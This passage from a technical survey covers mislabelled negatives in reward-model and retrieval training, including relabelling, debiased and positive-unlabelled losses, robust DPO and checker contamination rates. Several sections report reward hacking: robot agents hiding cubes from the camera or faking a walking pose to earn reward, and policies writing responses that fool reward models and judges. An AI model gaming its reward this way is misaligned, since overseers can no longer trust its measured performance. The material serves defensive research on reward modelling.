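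Applying these rules to reward models requires filtering with a scorer other than the reward model itself. On the train question, the false positive C scores 3.0 and the correct answer A scores 2.0. A filter that used the reward model's own scores to discard anything close to or above the chosen response would discard C, which is the response that mining is meant to find.

A percentage cutoff is also unsuitable for any scorer trained on preference pairs, because adding a constant to every score changes the cutoff but not the preferences. If A scores 2.0, the 95% cutoff is 1.9. If we add 10 to every score, the cutoff becomes 11.4, which corresponds to 1.4 on the old scale. Adding a constant doesn't affect a cutoff set at a fixed margin below the chosen response's score.

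### Relabelling

A negative passage that turns out to be relevant can also be relabelled as a positive. Thakur and colleagues first had the cheaper GPT-4o-mini compare each question's hard negatives with the labelled positive. GPT-4o then rechecked every question that GPT-4o-mini had flagged. They tried three ways of using the results and tested the retrievers on 16 BEIR datasets.

| Treatment of flagged negatives | E5-base (110 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B |
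|---|---|---|
| Left as negatives | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| Whole question removed | 50.6 | not tested |
| Flagged negatives removed | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Flagged negatives relabelled as positives | 51.5 | 51.8 |

Removing the mislabelled negatives made almost no difference, so most of the gain from relabelling must come from the extra positives. This fits the low contamination rate in these datasets. Filtering helped Moreira and colleagues much more because they started with far more mislabelled negatives. The gains from relabelling were larger on the seven datasets outside the training domains, where E5-base improved from 42.5 to 44.5.

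For comparison, Thakur and colleagues gained 1.0 point before any relabelling by removing eight of the 15 original training datasets, which cut the collection from 1.6 million question-passage pairs to 680,000. They chose which datasets to remove partly by the effect on BEIR, so the 1.0-point gain may be somewhat overstated.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an open model, Qwen3-32B, and judges negatives by the answers they contain. The model copies from each passage the words that answer the question, or reports that there are none. It then ranks these snippets together with the one from the labelled positive. *ARHN* relabels a negative as a positive if its snippet ranks above the positive's, and removes it from the training set if its snippet ranks lower, because it may be partly relevant. Passages without a snippet remain negatives.

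With a 7-billion-parameter retriever, this raised the BEIR average from 54.6 to 55.4. Removing the unclear passages without relabelling any gave 54.7, and relabelling without removing any gave 55.1, so here too the new positives helped more than the removals.

Choi and colleagues also report an improvement from 50.8 to 52.1 for E5-base, ahead of the 51.5 that Thakur and colleagues reached. That comparison is less reliable. The baseline scores in the two papers are identical on all 16 datasets, which suggests that Choi and colleagues reused Thakur and colleagues' scores instead of training their own baseline. Their scores for relabelling alone also match, on every dataset, the scores Thakur and colleagues report for a different method, removing the negatives that GPT-4o-mini flagged. This is probably a copying error.

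How well relabelling works depends heavily on the labeller. When Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B instead of the 32-billion-parameter model, the E5-base retriever scored 50.1, two points lower than with the larger model and below the baseline without relabelling. The smaller model too readily judged that passages answered the question. Out of ten negatives per question, it relabelled 3.1 and removed 3.9, while the larger model relabelled 1.6 and removed 2.2.

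Agreement with human judgments gave little indication of this. On 500 question-passage pairs, the smaller model had a kappa of 0.31 and the larger one 0.37. GPT-4o reached only 0.39 on a similar test by Thakur and colleagues. It made some plain mistakes, such as accepting passages about other food magazines as answers when asked which of two named publications is a food magazine. Finding out whether a labeller is good enough may therefore require training on its labels and measuring the result.

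### Subtracting the expected share of positives

Filtering and relabelling both require a second model that is better than the one in training. Wischounig and colleagues describe alternatives that change the loss instead. Label smoothing, for example, moves a little of the target probability from the positive to the negatives, so no single mislabelled negative has too much influence. It presumably also weakens the effect of genuine hard negatives.

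*Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much mislabelled negatives contribute to the loss in total and subtracts that amount, without identifying which negatives are mislabelled. The idea comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which uses labelled positives and unlabelled examples. Researchers have also applied positive-unlabelled learning to reward models.

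Suppose negatives come at random from an unlabelled collection in which a share τ⁺ of the items are really positives. This share is the *class prior*. With τ⁻ = 1 − τ⁺, the distribution p of unlabelled items is a mixture of the positives' distribution p⁺ and the true negatives' distribution p⁻:

p = τ⁺p⁺ + τ⁻p⁻, and therefore p⁻ = (p − τ⁺p⁺) / τ⁻.

The contrastive loss depends on the negatives only through the sum of exp(s), where s is an item's similarity to the query. The same subtraction gives the average of exp(s) over true negatives:

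E⁻[exp(s)] = ( E[exp(s)] − τ⁺ · E⁺[exp(s)] ) / τ⁻.

Both averages on the right can be estimated, the first from unlabelled items and the second from known positives. If g is the resulting estimate, N the number of negatives and s⁺ the similarity of the positive, the debiased loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / ( exp(s⁺) + N · g ) ].

In a small sample the subtraction can produce a negative number, so Chuang and colleagues never let g fall below exp(−1/t), the lowest value exp(s) can take when s is a cosine similarity divided by a temperature t.

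Here is a made-up case with ten unlabelled items and a class prior of 10%. True negatives have a similarity of 0, so exp(s) = 1. Positives, both known and hidden, have a similarity of 1.6, so exp(s) = 4.95. The correct value of g is always 1.

| Hidden positives among the ten | Average of exp(s) | Corrected value g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 3.77 | 3.64 |

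When the sample contains one hidden positive, which is the expected number, the ordinary loss is 1.34 and the debiased loss is 1.10, the same as with ten true negatives. The correction is too large when there are no hidden positives and too small when there are two. These errors cancel over many samples if the class prior is right.

The last row uses a contamination rate of 70%, as in Qu and colleagues' check. The correction is still set for 10%, so it removes almost nothing. It works for randomly drawn negatives but fails for mined ones unless someone adjusts the prior.

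In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, the correction improved accuracy by 4.26% on STL10, an image set with few labels, and raised it from 73.6% to 74.6% on a 100-class image set. For sentences, it helped on four of six tasks. They tuned the class prior as a setting, and their theory assumes all classes are about equally common.

*Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) corrects each example separately instead of assuming a constant prior. Preference data would need this too, because a policy's responses may be nearly all good for an easy prompt and nearly all bad for a hard one.

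The known positives must also resemble the hidden ones. In the image experiments, the known positive is an altered copy of the original picture, while a hidden positive is a different picture of the same kind of object. In preference data, the chosen response may come from a person or a stronger model, while the good responses hidden among the mined negatives come from the policy. If the reward model scores these two groups differently, the subtraction removes the wrong amount.

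### Combining the correction with hardness

Robinson and colleagues extended the debiased loss to hard negatives. They give each unlabelled item a weight proportional to exp(βs), so that items similar to the query count for more. A parameter β sets how strongly, and β = 0 gives Chuang and colleagues' loss. If q is the reweighted distribution of unlabelled items and q⁺ that of positives, they recover the true negatives with the same subtraction as before:

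q⁻ = (q − τ⁺q⁺) / τ⁻.

This takes two extra lines of code and no extra sampling, because it only reweights items that are already in the batch.

However, the formula keeps the old class prior even though reweighting raises the share of positives. In the made-up case with one hidden positive and β = 1, that item has 4.95 of a total weight of 13.95, or 35%. Subtracting a share of 10% gives g = 2.12, while subtracting 35% would give the correct value of 1. The formula therefore corrects too little when positives are more similar to the query than negatives, and the shortfall grows as harder items get more weight.

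Robinson and colleagues got the highest accuracy on STL10 by combining hard sampling with the correction. The two methods did about equally well on their own, and each beat ordinary contrastive learning. With 510 negatives per image, the combination beat ordinary contrastive learning by 7.3 percentage points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, another image set. It beat the correction alone by 3.2 and 1.9 points. On the simpler CIFAR-10, the small gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew.

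Raising β did not always help. Robinson and colleagues suspected this was because the altered copies were poor stand-ins for real positives, so they repeated the experiment using labels to choose true positives. Accuracy then rose with β until it levelled off, although the negatives were still unlabelled. This supports their explanation and suggests that the unadjusted class prior did little harm in that experiment. For a reward model, it means a sample of verified good responses from the policy could be worth collecting even if nobody can label all the mined negatives.

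The evidence for text is weaker. When Robinson and colleagues trained sentence embeddings, combining hard sampling with the correction caused numerical problems, so they turned the correction off. Hard sampling alone matched or beat the baseline on five of six tasks, but this result doesn't show whether the correction would protect a model trained on mined text.

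## Checking mined responses before a reward model learns from them

Retrieval researchers deal with mislabelled negatives by filtering them out, relabelling them, or subtracting their expected effect from the loss. How well any of these methods works for a reward model depends heavily on what fraction of the mined responses are bad. When bad responses are rare, most of the responses that even an accurate checker flags as bad are actually good.

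Suppose engineers collect the 1,000 highest-scoring responses and 10% of them are bad. Their checker catches 90% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 90 of the 100 bad responses and 90 of the 900 good ones, so half of the 180 responses labelled as negatives are actually good. The table shows how that fraction changes with the share of bad responses.

| Bad responses among the 1,000 | Bad ones caught | Good ones flagged | Contamination rate |
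|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 250 | 225 | 75 | 25% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 800 | 720 | 20 | 3% |

A better search can therefore help as much as a better checker. Human raters confirmed 79% to 100% of Adv-RM's attacks, so this checker would leave a contamination rate of 3% or less. Only 7.6% of the ordinary over-optimized policy's responses were successful attacks. If the rest were good, the same checker would leave a contamination rate of 57%. Contamination also grows as the defense succeeds, since each round of retraining should leave fewer bad responses among the highest-scoring ones.

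How often the checker wrongly flags good responses matters more than how often it misses bad ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 responses are bad, and the checker flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The contamination rate, meaning the share of flagged responses that are actually good, is then 50%. Catching every bad response only lowers it to 47%, while flagging 1% of good responses instead of 10% lowers it to 9%. A checker for mined responses should therefore reject only those it is confident are bad. It will miss some false positives, but those can turn up again in the next round.

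### What flipped labels do to a reward model

If a mined response is really better than the chosen response in its pair, using it as a negative flips the label. (If the two are equally good, it turns a tie into a loss.) Suppose people prefer one response to another with probability 0.9, which in the Bradley-Terry model is a score gap of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If random errors flip a share ε of the labels, the better response wins in the data with probability

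(1 − ε) · 0.9 + ε · 0.1.

With 20% of labels flipped, the probability that a label favors the better response is 0.74, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.05. The last column below gives the odds that a policy trained with β = 1 picks the better response, if both responses were equally likely before training.

| Labels flipped | Learned preference | Score gap | Policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
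| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Randomly flipping labels shrinks the gap between the better and worse responses, but the better one stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. At that point the labels no longer show which response is better, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

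Flips do more harm when they concentrate on one kind of response. Suppose a checker rejects every correct answer that doesn't show its working, and such answers are the better response in 20% of the pairs. The overall flip rate is again 20%, but the reward model can detect which answers lack working, so it learns a preference of 0.1 and a gap of −2.20 for those pairs. The policy then picks the worse response by 9 to 1, and more data reinforces the error.

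A low overall flip rate can hide labelling errors concentrated in one kind of answer. Ninety mislabelled pairs in a dataset of 10,000 are less than 1% of the labels, but they may be the only pairs with a certain kind of good answer.

Real checkers make mistakes that are concentrated in certain kinds of problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A reward model trained on the verifier's rejections could learn that correct solutions to hard problems are bad.

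### Treating an agent's behavior as unlabelled

Instead of labelling every mined response, one can treat them all as a mixture of good and bad. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, took this approach with simulated robots. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's behavior from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behavior the classifier classifies as the expert's.

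GAIL uses everything the agent does as a negative example, as GAD does with a policy's responses. In both methods, more of these labels become wrong as training goes on. GAIL's classifier can then separate the agent's successes from the expert's only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in the camera image, so it gives successful attempts a low reward. Xu and Denil argue that the classifier should separate success from failure. The expert's runs are known successes, and the agent's runs are unlabelled because nobody has checked which of them succeeded.

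Let P be the known positives, U the unlabelled examples, and η the share of U that is really positive. Write L(P, 1) for the classifier's average loss on P when the correct label is 1, and L(U, 0) for its average loss on U when the correct label is 0. Since U is a mixture, L(U, 0) contains a contribution from hidden positives, which η · L(P, 0) estimates. The loss to minimize is

η · L(P, 1) + max( −γ, L(U, 0) − η · L(P, 0) ).

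The debiased contrastive loss is based on the same subtraction. The maximum stops a neural network from gaining anything by memorizing the known positives. Suppose η = 0.5, L(U, 0) = 1.2 and L(P, 0) = 2.0, so the estimated loss on true negatives is 0.2. If the network memorizes the known positives, L(P, 0) might rise to 6.0 while L(U, 0) stays the same. The estimate then falls to −1.8, although a true loss can't be negative. γ allows a little slack, and Xu and Denil set it to zero in all but one of their six main settings.

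They used the same loss to guard against reward hacking. Here a reward model learns from states that already have reward labels, and those states serve as the positives, because the model is accurate on them. The agent's own states are unlabelled, since the reward model may or may not be right about them. A classifier D learns to tell reliable states from unreliable ones, and the agent receives

r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

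Xu and Denil tested this on a two-legged walker and on a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The reward models took only camera images as input and learned from 50 runs each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Without the gate, the agents hacked the reward. The walker held a walking pose without moving. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana but kept earning reward because its gripper was out of view, and in the stacking task, it hid the cubes from the camera.

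With the gate, agents came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward in lifting, and performance in stacking also reached its best level. With a gate trained with the agent's states as negatives, performance on both tasks improved at first and then got worse. Taking the lowest score from several reward models, a common defense, also eventually failed on the walker.

The result depended on η. In the imitation version of the lifting task, low values made the classifier label everything a failure, and high values made it label everything a success. A value of 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil found good values by trial and error, between 0.25 and 0.7 depending on the task, and kept them fixed, although the share of successes grows as an agent learns.

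They report these results mostly as learning curves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* by Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), a follow-up on similar tasks, reports numerical results. Each task had 8,000 recorded attempts, about a quarter of them successful. Between 161 and 298 successes per task served as demonstrations and all other attempts were unlabelled, so a little under a quarter of the unlabelled attempts were successes. The table gives the average return, out of a possible 400, on two of the four tasks.

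| Reward used to train the agent | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every unlabelled state | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier with unlabelled states as negatives | 173 | 232 |
| Positive-unlabelled classifier | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Treating successes as failures was costly, and the positive-unlabelled loss recovered only part of what was lost. Each figure averages three runs.

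The gate can't be applied directly to language, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. On the train question, replacing unreliable scores with 0 would lower the false positive C's score from 3.0, but it would also raise the vague answer D's score from −1.0 if that score were classed as unreliable. A version for language would need a fallback score lower than those of ordinary answers to the same prompt.

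### What a pairwise version would need

The subtraction itself carries over to preference pairs. If a share c of mined pairs are mislabelled, the average loss on the correctly labelled ones is

( average loss on all mined pairs − c · average loss on mislabelled pairs ) / (1 − c),

and training would again have to stop this estimate from going below zero. In the train example, the genuine pair "A over C" has a loss of 1.31 and the mislabelled pair "B over A" has a loss of 1.70. If the data contain equal numbers of each and c is set correctly to 0.5, the formula gives 1.31. The push to lower A's score cancels out.

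The formula requires an estimate of c and a sample of mined responses that someone has verified as good. One small audit can provide both. If a person checks 50 randomly chosen mined negatives and finds that 25 are good, the estimate of c is 50%, give or take 14 points, and those 25 are the sample. As with the debiased loss, the rate should vary by type of prompt.

No published work appears to have trained a language reward model on mined pairs this way, though several studies have done something similar. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated user behavior, where copying a response marks it as good but not copying it is little evidence of its quality. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation in true preferences that the models' scores explain.

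| Training loss | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied responses as negatives | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise loss corrected for hidden positives | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Non-negative positive-unlabelled loss | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Their method, with a separate copying probability for each response | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The pairwise loss, which comes from recommender systems, did worse than the non-negative loss. But R² is an unfair test of it, because a pairwise loss learns only the differences between scores, not their level. People often copy factual answers but rarely copy conversation, even when they like it, so the share of hidden positives can vary. The gain in the last row supports allowing for this.

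*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to pairs but doesn't train a reward model. It treats pairs ranked by people as positives and pairs ranked only by a judge as unlabelled. It represents each pair by the direction from the worse response to the better one in a language model's internal representation. It reverses the judge's verdict when a pair's direction is too far from those of the human-ranked pairs.

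This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge's agreement with people from 38–59%, depending on the type of question, to 63–68%. A Qwen judge started at 56–69%, and its agreement rose on four of six question types and fell by less than one percentage point on the other two. The representation comes from a reward model by default, so an engineer checking that same reward model would want a representation from another source.

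### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Other methods leave the wrong labels in the data and change the preference loss. If errors flip every label with the same known probability ε, robust DPO (rDPO) removes their average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[ (1 − ε) · loss(y⁺, y⁻) − ε · loss(y⁻, y⁺) ] / (1 − 2ε).

When the label is right, the correction counts the true loss slightly too much and subtracts some of the reversed loss, and it swaps the two losses when the label is wrong. On average, the reversed loss cancels and only the true loss remains. The denominator shrinks to zero as ε, the fraction of mislabelled pairs, approaches 50%, so the correction fails when half the mined pairs are mislabelled.

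The guarantee also requires flips to be independent, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). A common alternative gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, because mislabeled pairs often have a high loss. According to the same paper, difficult pairs with correct labels have a high loss too. Once a model has fitted a set of targeted flips, the correct pairs that contradict those flips have the high loss.

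Newer methods estimate the reliability of each pair separately. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, ignores the pair when that probability is 50%, and trains toward the opposite label when it is higher. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) keep full weight on any pair the model agrees with and lower it for pairs the model strongly contradicts. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. The table shows how often a reward model preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO and no added flips.

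| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO, their method | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods did no worse as flips increased, but this doesn't seem to be because they identified which labels were wrong. PLC-DPO, an earlier 2026 method, spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels and did just as well. RW-DPO found about 30% of the flips but also flagged 11% to 13% of the correct pairs. Both methods beat DPO even without added flips, so some of the benefit has another source, possibly errors already in the original labels.

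Luo and colleagues show a limit on what any such method can find. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct and the true score gap is d, the best test of that single label still errs with probability 1/(1 + e^d). For a true preference of 0.9, that is 10%, even if the tester knows the true preference. Finding every flip among 10,000 pairs requires gaps of more than 9, which correspond to preferences above 99.99%. A second independent label for a doubtful pair gives more information than a better loss function.

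Label flips that depend on a feature of the responses are still hard to correct. In simulations with known true preferences, Luo and colleagues found that the angle between the learned and true directions of preference was 0.59 with ordinary DPO, 0.57 with RW-DPO, and 0.15 when training used the correct labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure with verifiers. When wrong reference answers came from a model's own mistakes, a correction for label noise didn't help, even when it used the true error rates.

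A small set of trusted labels can help check mined responses. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flipped labels with a probability that depended on a reward model's score, which resembles the errors in mined data. It kept 5% of the labels clean and used them to estimate the probability that each response's label was wrong. On HelpSteer, R² was −0.19 with no correction, 0.10 with a single error rate for all responses, and 0.34 with a separate rate for each. The best method without clean labels reached 0.29. *CleanRM* scores responses one at a time, as does *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). Pan and colleagues leave a version for pairs to future work.

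Mined data pose another problem for these robust losses, which treat strong disagreement between model and label as a sign that the label is wrong. Mining selects pairs because the reward model disagrees with their labels. If RW-DPO computed its weights from the old reward model, it could discard or reverse "A over C", the correction the model needs most. It computes them after an initial round of training on all the pairs, which gives the model a chance to learn a consistent set of corrections first. RW-DPO might still discard or reverse the corrections for a rare exploit if there are only a few of them.

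### Comparing the checkers

The table below uses the contamination formula to compare different kinds of checker. The first three rows use error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for mathematics problems. The last two use the 5% to 20% error rates that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for human annotation, and assume that people err equally often in both directions.

| Checker | Bad responses caught | Good responses rejected | Contamination if 10% are bad | Contamination if 50% are bad |
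|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 100% | 10.4% | 48% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 66.4% | 16.2% | 69% | 20% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 98.0% | 39.2% | 78% | 29% |
| Person, 5% errors | 95% | 5% | 32% | 5% |
| Person, 20% errors | 80% | 20% | 69% | 20% |

None of these checks is good enough alone when only a tenth of the responses are bad. Their rates could be worse on mined responses, because they were measured on ordinary or artificially corrupted responses, not ones selected for fooling a reward model.

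Programs that compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. That would have been the contamination rate if those rejections had been used as negatives. On general science questions, such programs rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

Checkers that accept wrong answers are often easy to repair. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a deliberately careless mathematics checker that accepted 83% of wrong test answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. For code, the false-positive rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed text as a result, and to zero with hidden tests, which the policy never sees. Both zeros apply only to errors the experiment generated. Replacing one public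 mathematics checker with a stricter one removed its ten false positives in 60 wrong answers, but also reduced the share of responses the checker could read from 90% to 76%.

The quality of hidden tests depends on who writes them. Gupta and Joshi found that 61.9% of the tests language models wrote for software repairs were defective, meaning they rejected the known correct patch. Mining with those tests would mislabel correct patches as negatives.

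Judges can grade open-ended answers that no program can check, but their accuracy varies widely. On difficult grading criteria that had caused disagreement, 18 judges had balanced accuracies (50% for guessing) ranging from 56% to 85%.

Human labels are the usual standard, but they contain mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on steps in mathematical solutions, are wrong. Human checking is also expensive, so it makes sense to use it only on responses that a cheaper checker has flagged. In the opening example, a person with a 5% error rate would check the 180 flagged responses instead of all 1,000. They would confirm about 86 of the 90 bad ones and wrongly confirm four or five of the 90 good ones, which lowers the contamination rate from 50% to 5%.

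### Errors that the checker shares

That calculation holds only if the person and the first checker make independent mistakes. If both reject the same kind of good answers, the second check removes none of them and the contamination rate stays at 50%.

A checker will miss errors that it shares with the reward model. If both overrate confident answers, those answers will appear among the mined responses, but the checker will approve them and they will never become negatives. A checker identical to the reward model would find nothing wrong with any high-scoring response. Adv-RM's disagreement filter likewise misses errors shared by the models it compares.

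Repeating the process concentrates these errors. Suppose 100 mined responses are bad, and the checker makes the same mistake as the reward model on 30 of them. It catches 90% of the other 70, and retraining removes everything it catches. That leaves 37 bad responses, 30 of which the checker can't detect. If engineers also use this checker to measure progress, they will conclude that they have removed 90% of the errors when they have removed 63%.

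Adding judges helps less than it would if their verdicts were independent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the verdicts of nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes, and methods for combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between them and nine independent ones. In another, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality.

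A useful checker needs information that the reward model lacks, such as a reference answer, the result of running the code, or a person who looks up the facts. Its mistakes will differ from the reward model's, so it will sometimes reject good answers that the reward model scored correctly. It is worth measuring how often this happens on a sample of mined responses before the reward model trains on the rest.

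## How hard the negatives should be, and in what order

Once a check has removed the good responses from a mined set, engineers have to decide how hard the remaining negatives should be and when to introduce them. Researchers have tested several rules for this on image and retrieval tasks, and have more recently run similar experiments on preference pairs. The results are difficult to compare because researchers define "hard" differently.

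### Three meanings of hardness

In retrieval, a hard negative is an irrelevant document that an embedding model places close to the query. For a reward model, it is a rejected response with a high score. In work on policies, it can be a rejected response whose text closely resembles the chosen response, or one that the policy is likely to write.

The train question shows how these can disagree. The chosen response is A, the correct answer with working. The similarity and overlap figures are invented.

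| Candidate negative | Similarity to the question | Reward-model score | Overlap with A's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: "16:15", nothing else | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C: long, confident and wrong | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| D: "Some time in the afternoon" | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

D is a harder negative than B when measured by similarity to the question, but an easier one when measured by score. B is the hardest negative when measured by overlap with A, even though B is correct. B, C and D start out equally hard when measured by likelihood, because the starting policy gives each response a probability of 25%. Their hardness by this measure changes as the policy trains, and after optimization with β = 1, C has a probability of 68% and D has 1%.

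Measures of difficulty also disagree on real data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how difficult preference pairs were for DPO to learn. Neither response length nor the gap between the two responses' scores predicted this difficulty well, whether the scores came from a separate reward model or from GPT-4.

When mining negatives, the score matters most, because a bad response is a false positive only if the reward model scores it highly. Textual similarity can still help in choosing which better response to pair it with. A and C differ in length, tone and correctness, so a reward model trained on "A over C" might learn to mark down long answers instead of wrong ones. A pair that differs only in one step of arithmetic gives the model fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

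### Rules from image and text embedding

Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on *semi-hard* negatives. Let d(a, p) be the squared distance between two photographs of the same person in the embedding, and d(a, n) the squared distance from the first photograph to one of somebody else. The negative is semi-hard if

d(a, p) < d(a, n) < d(a, p) + α,

where the margin α was 0.2. The model already ranks such a photograph correctly, but only just. The rule leaves out photographs that the model ranks wrongly, partly because training on the very hardest ones early on can make the model collapse.

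Applied to reward scores, the same rule would keep rejected responses that score slightly below the chosen one. With A as the chosen response and a margin of 2, it would keep only B, a correct answer, and, like the retrieval filters, would discard the false positive C.

Other rules leave out both the easiest and the hardest items. Conditional negative sampling, a method for images, draws negatives whose similarity to the query falls between a lower and an upper percentile. Moreira and colleagues' simplest filter also removed the hardest items, by discarding the ten highest-ranked passages.

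Whether a ring makes sense depends on how many of its pairs are mislabelled. A correctly labelled pair pushes the scores in the right direction with weight w, and a mislabelled one pushes them the wrong way with a similar weight. If a share c of the pairs is mislabelled, the average useful push is w(1 − 2c). The weights and contamination rates below are invented.

| Negatives | Weight w | Mislabelled without a check | Useful push | Mislabelled after a check | Useful push |
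|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 1% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 20% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.47 |
| Hardest | 0.9 | 45% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.72 |

The hardest negatives are the most useful if they have been checked. Without checking, negatives of medium difficulty are the most useful, and the hardest are no better than easy ones. Training only on a ring of medium-difficulty negatives therefore partly substitutes for checking.

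Choosing negatives by similarity doesn't always help much. In *An Empirical Study of Graph Contrastive Learning*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared four strategies for graph data, including conditional sampling, the debiased loss and hardness weights. They concluded that current strategies based on embedding similarity brought only limited improvements.

Refreshed negatives, such as those of Xiong and colleagues, automatically become harder as the retriever improves. Adv-RM's rounds and APRM's alternating training do something similar for reward models.

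### Changing the hardness during training

Robinson and colleagues weight each negative by exp(βs), so β controls how hard the negatives are. On tinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, raising β from 0 to 1 increased accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. With β = 1, the model also trained faster, matching 400 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary contrastive learning after 60 epochs on STL10 and 125 on CIFAR-100.

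Of the β values they examined closely on CIFAR-100, 0.5 gave the highest accuracy. At β = 6, accuracy was lower and the similarities of same-class and different-class pairs overlapped more. Their experiment with true positives suggests that the remaining mislabelled negatives caused this.

They also tried annealing β, lowering it to zero in equal steps during training. They reasoned that hard negatives provide a useful signal early on, while mislabelled ones do more damage once the embedding is good. Annealing nearly matched the accuracy of the best fixed β and made the starting value matter less. Raising β during training instead worked about as well, so the benefit probably comes from covering a range of values rather than from their order.

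### Hard Preference Sampling

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, applied a similar weight to preference training. HPS stands for Hard Preference Sampling. For each prompt it picks one rejected response y at random, with probability

q(y) = exp(γ · r(x, y)) / Σⱼ exp(γ · r(x, yⱼ)),

where r is a reward model's score and the sum covers all the rejected responses to the prompt. A positive γ favors high-scoring responses and a negative γ favors low-scoring ones. Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, changing it after every fifth of the run.

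This schedule is steep. At γ = 5, a response is about 148 times as likely to be picked as one that scores a point lower. On the train question, with A as the chosen response, D would be picked 99.9% of the time at γ = −5, each of the other three would be picked equally often at γ = 0, and C would almost always be picked at γ = 5. Unless the scores are very close together, training moves from nearly the easiest negatives to nearly the hardest, with a short mixed stage in between.

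Zou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. They added 100 generated responses per prompt and scored them with a Skywork reward model. Their ordinary DPO baseline paired the most preferred response with the least preferred one, so they were largely comparing hard negatives with easy ones.

On the Anthropic data, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge preferred the HPS policy's responses 58.7% of the time and the baseline's 13.6%, with the rest tied. A separate reward model scored the two almost equally, averaging 0.430 for HPS and 0.431 for the baseline. In a small study with 20 raters and 30 prompts from both datasets, people gave HPS 3.93 out of 5 and the baseline 3.82.

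The clearest change was in the gap between the policy's implicit scores for chosen and rejected responses, which rose from 0.35 to 2.72. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy rejects harmful content more strongly. But the loss itself may explain part of the increase. It counts the sampled response N times, to stand in for all N rejected responses. With one sampled response, that gives

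loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − log N ),

where r is now the policy's implicit score. With about 100 rejected responses, log N is 4.6, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped. The gap also grew from 0.60 with 5 responses per prompt to 2.72 with 100, as this explanation would predict, although larger sets also contain harder negatives.

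These comparisons change the loss, the selection and the schedule at once, so they don't show whether raising γ during training helped. At γ = 5, the rejected response is usually the second best of about 100, which may be a good answer.

### Where to take the rejected response from

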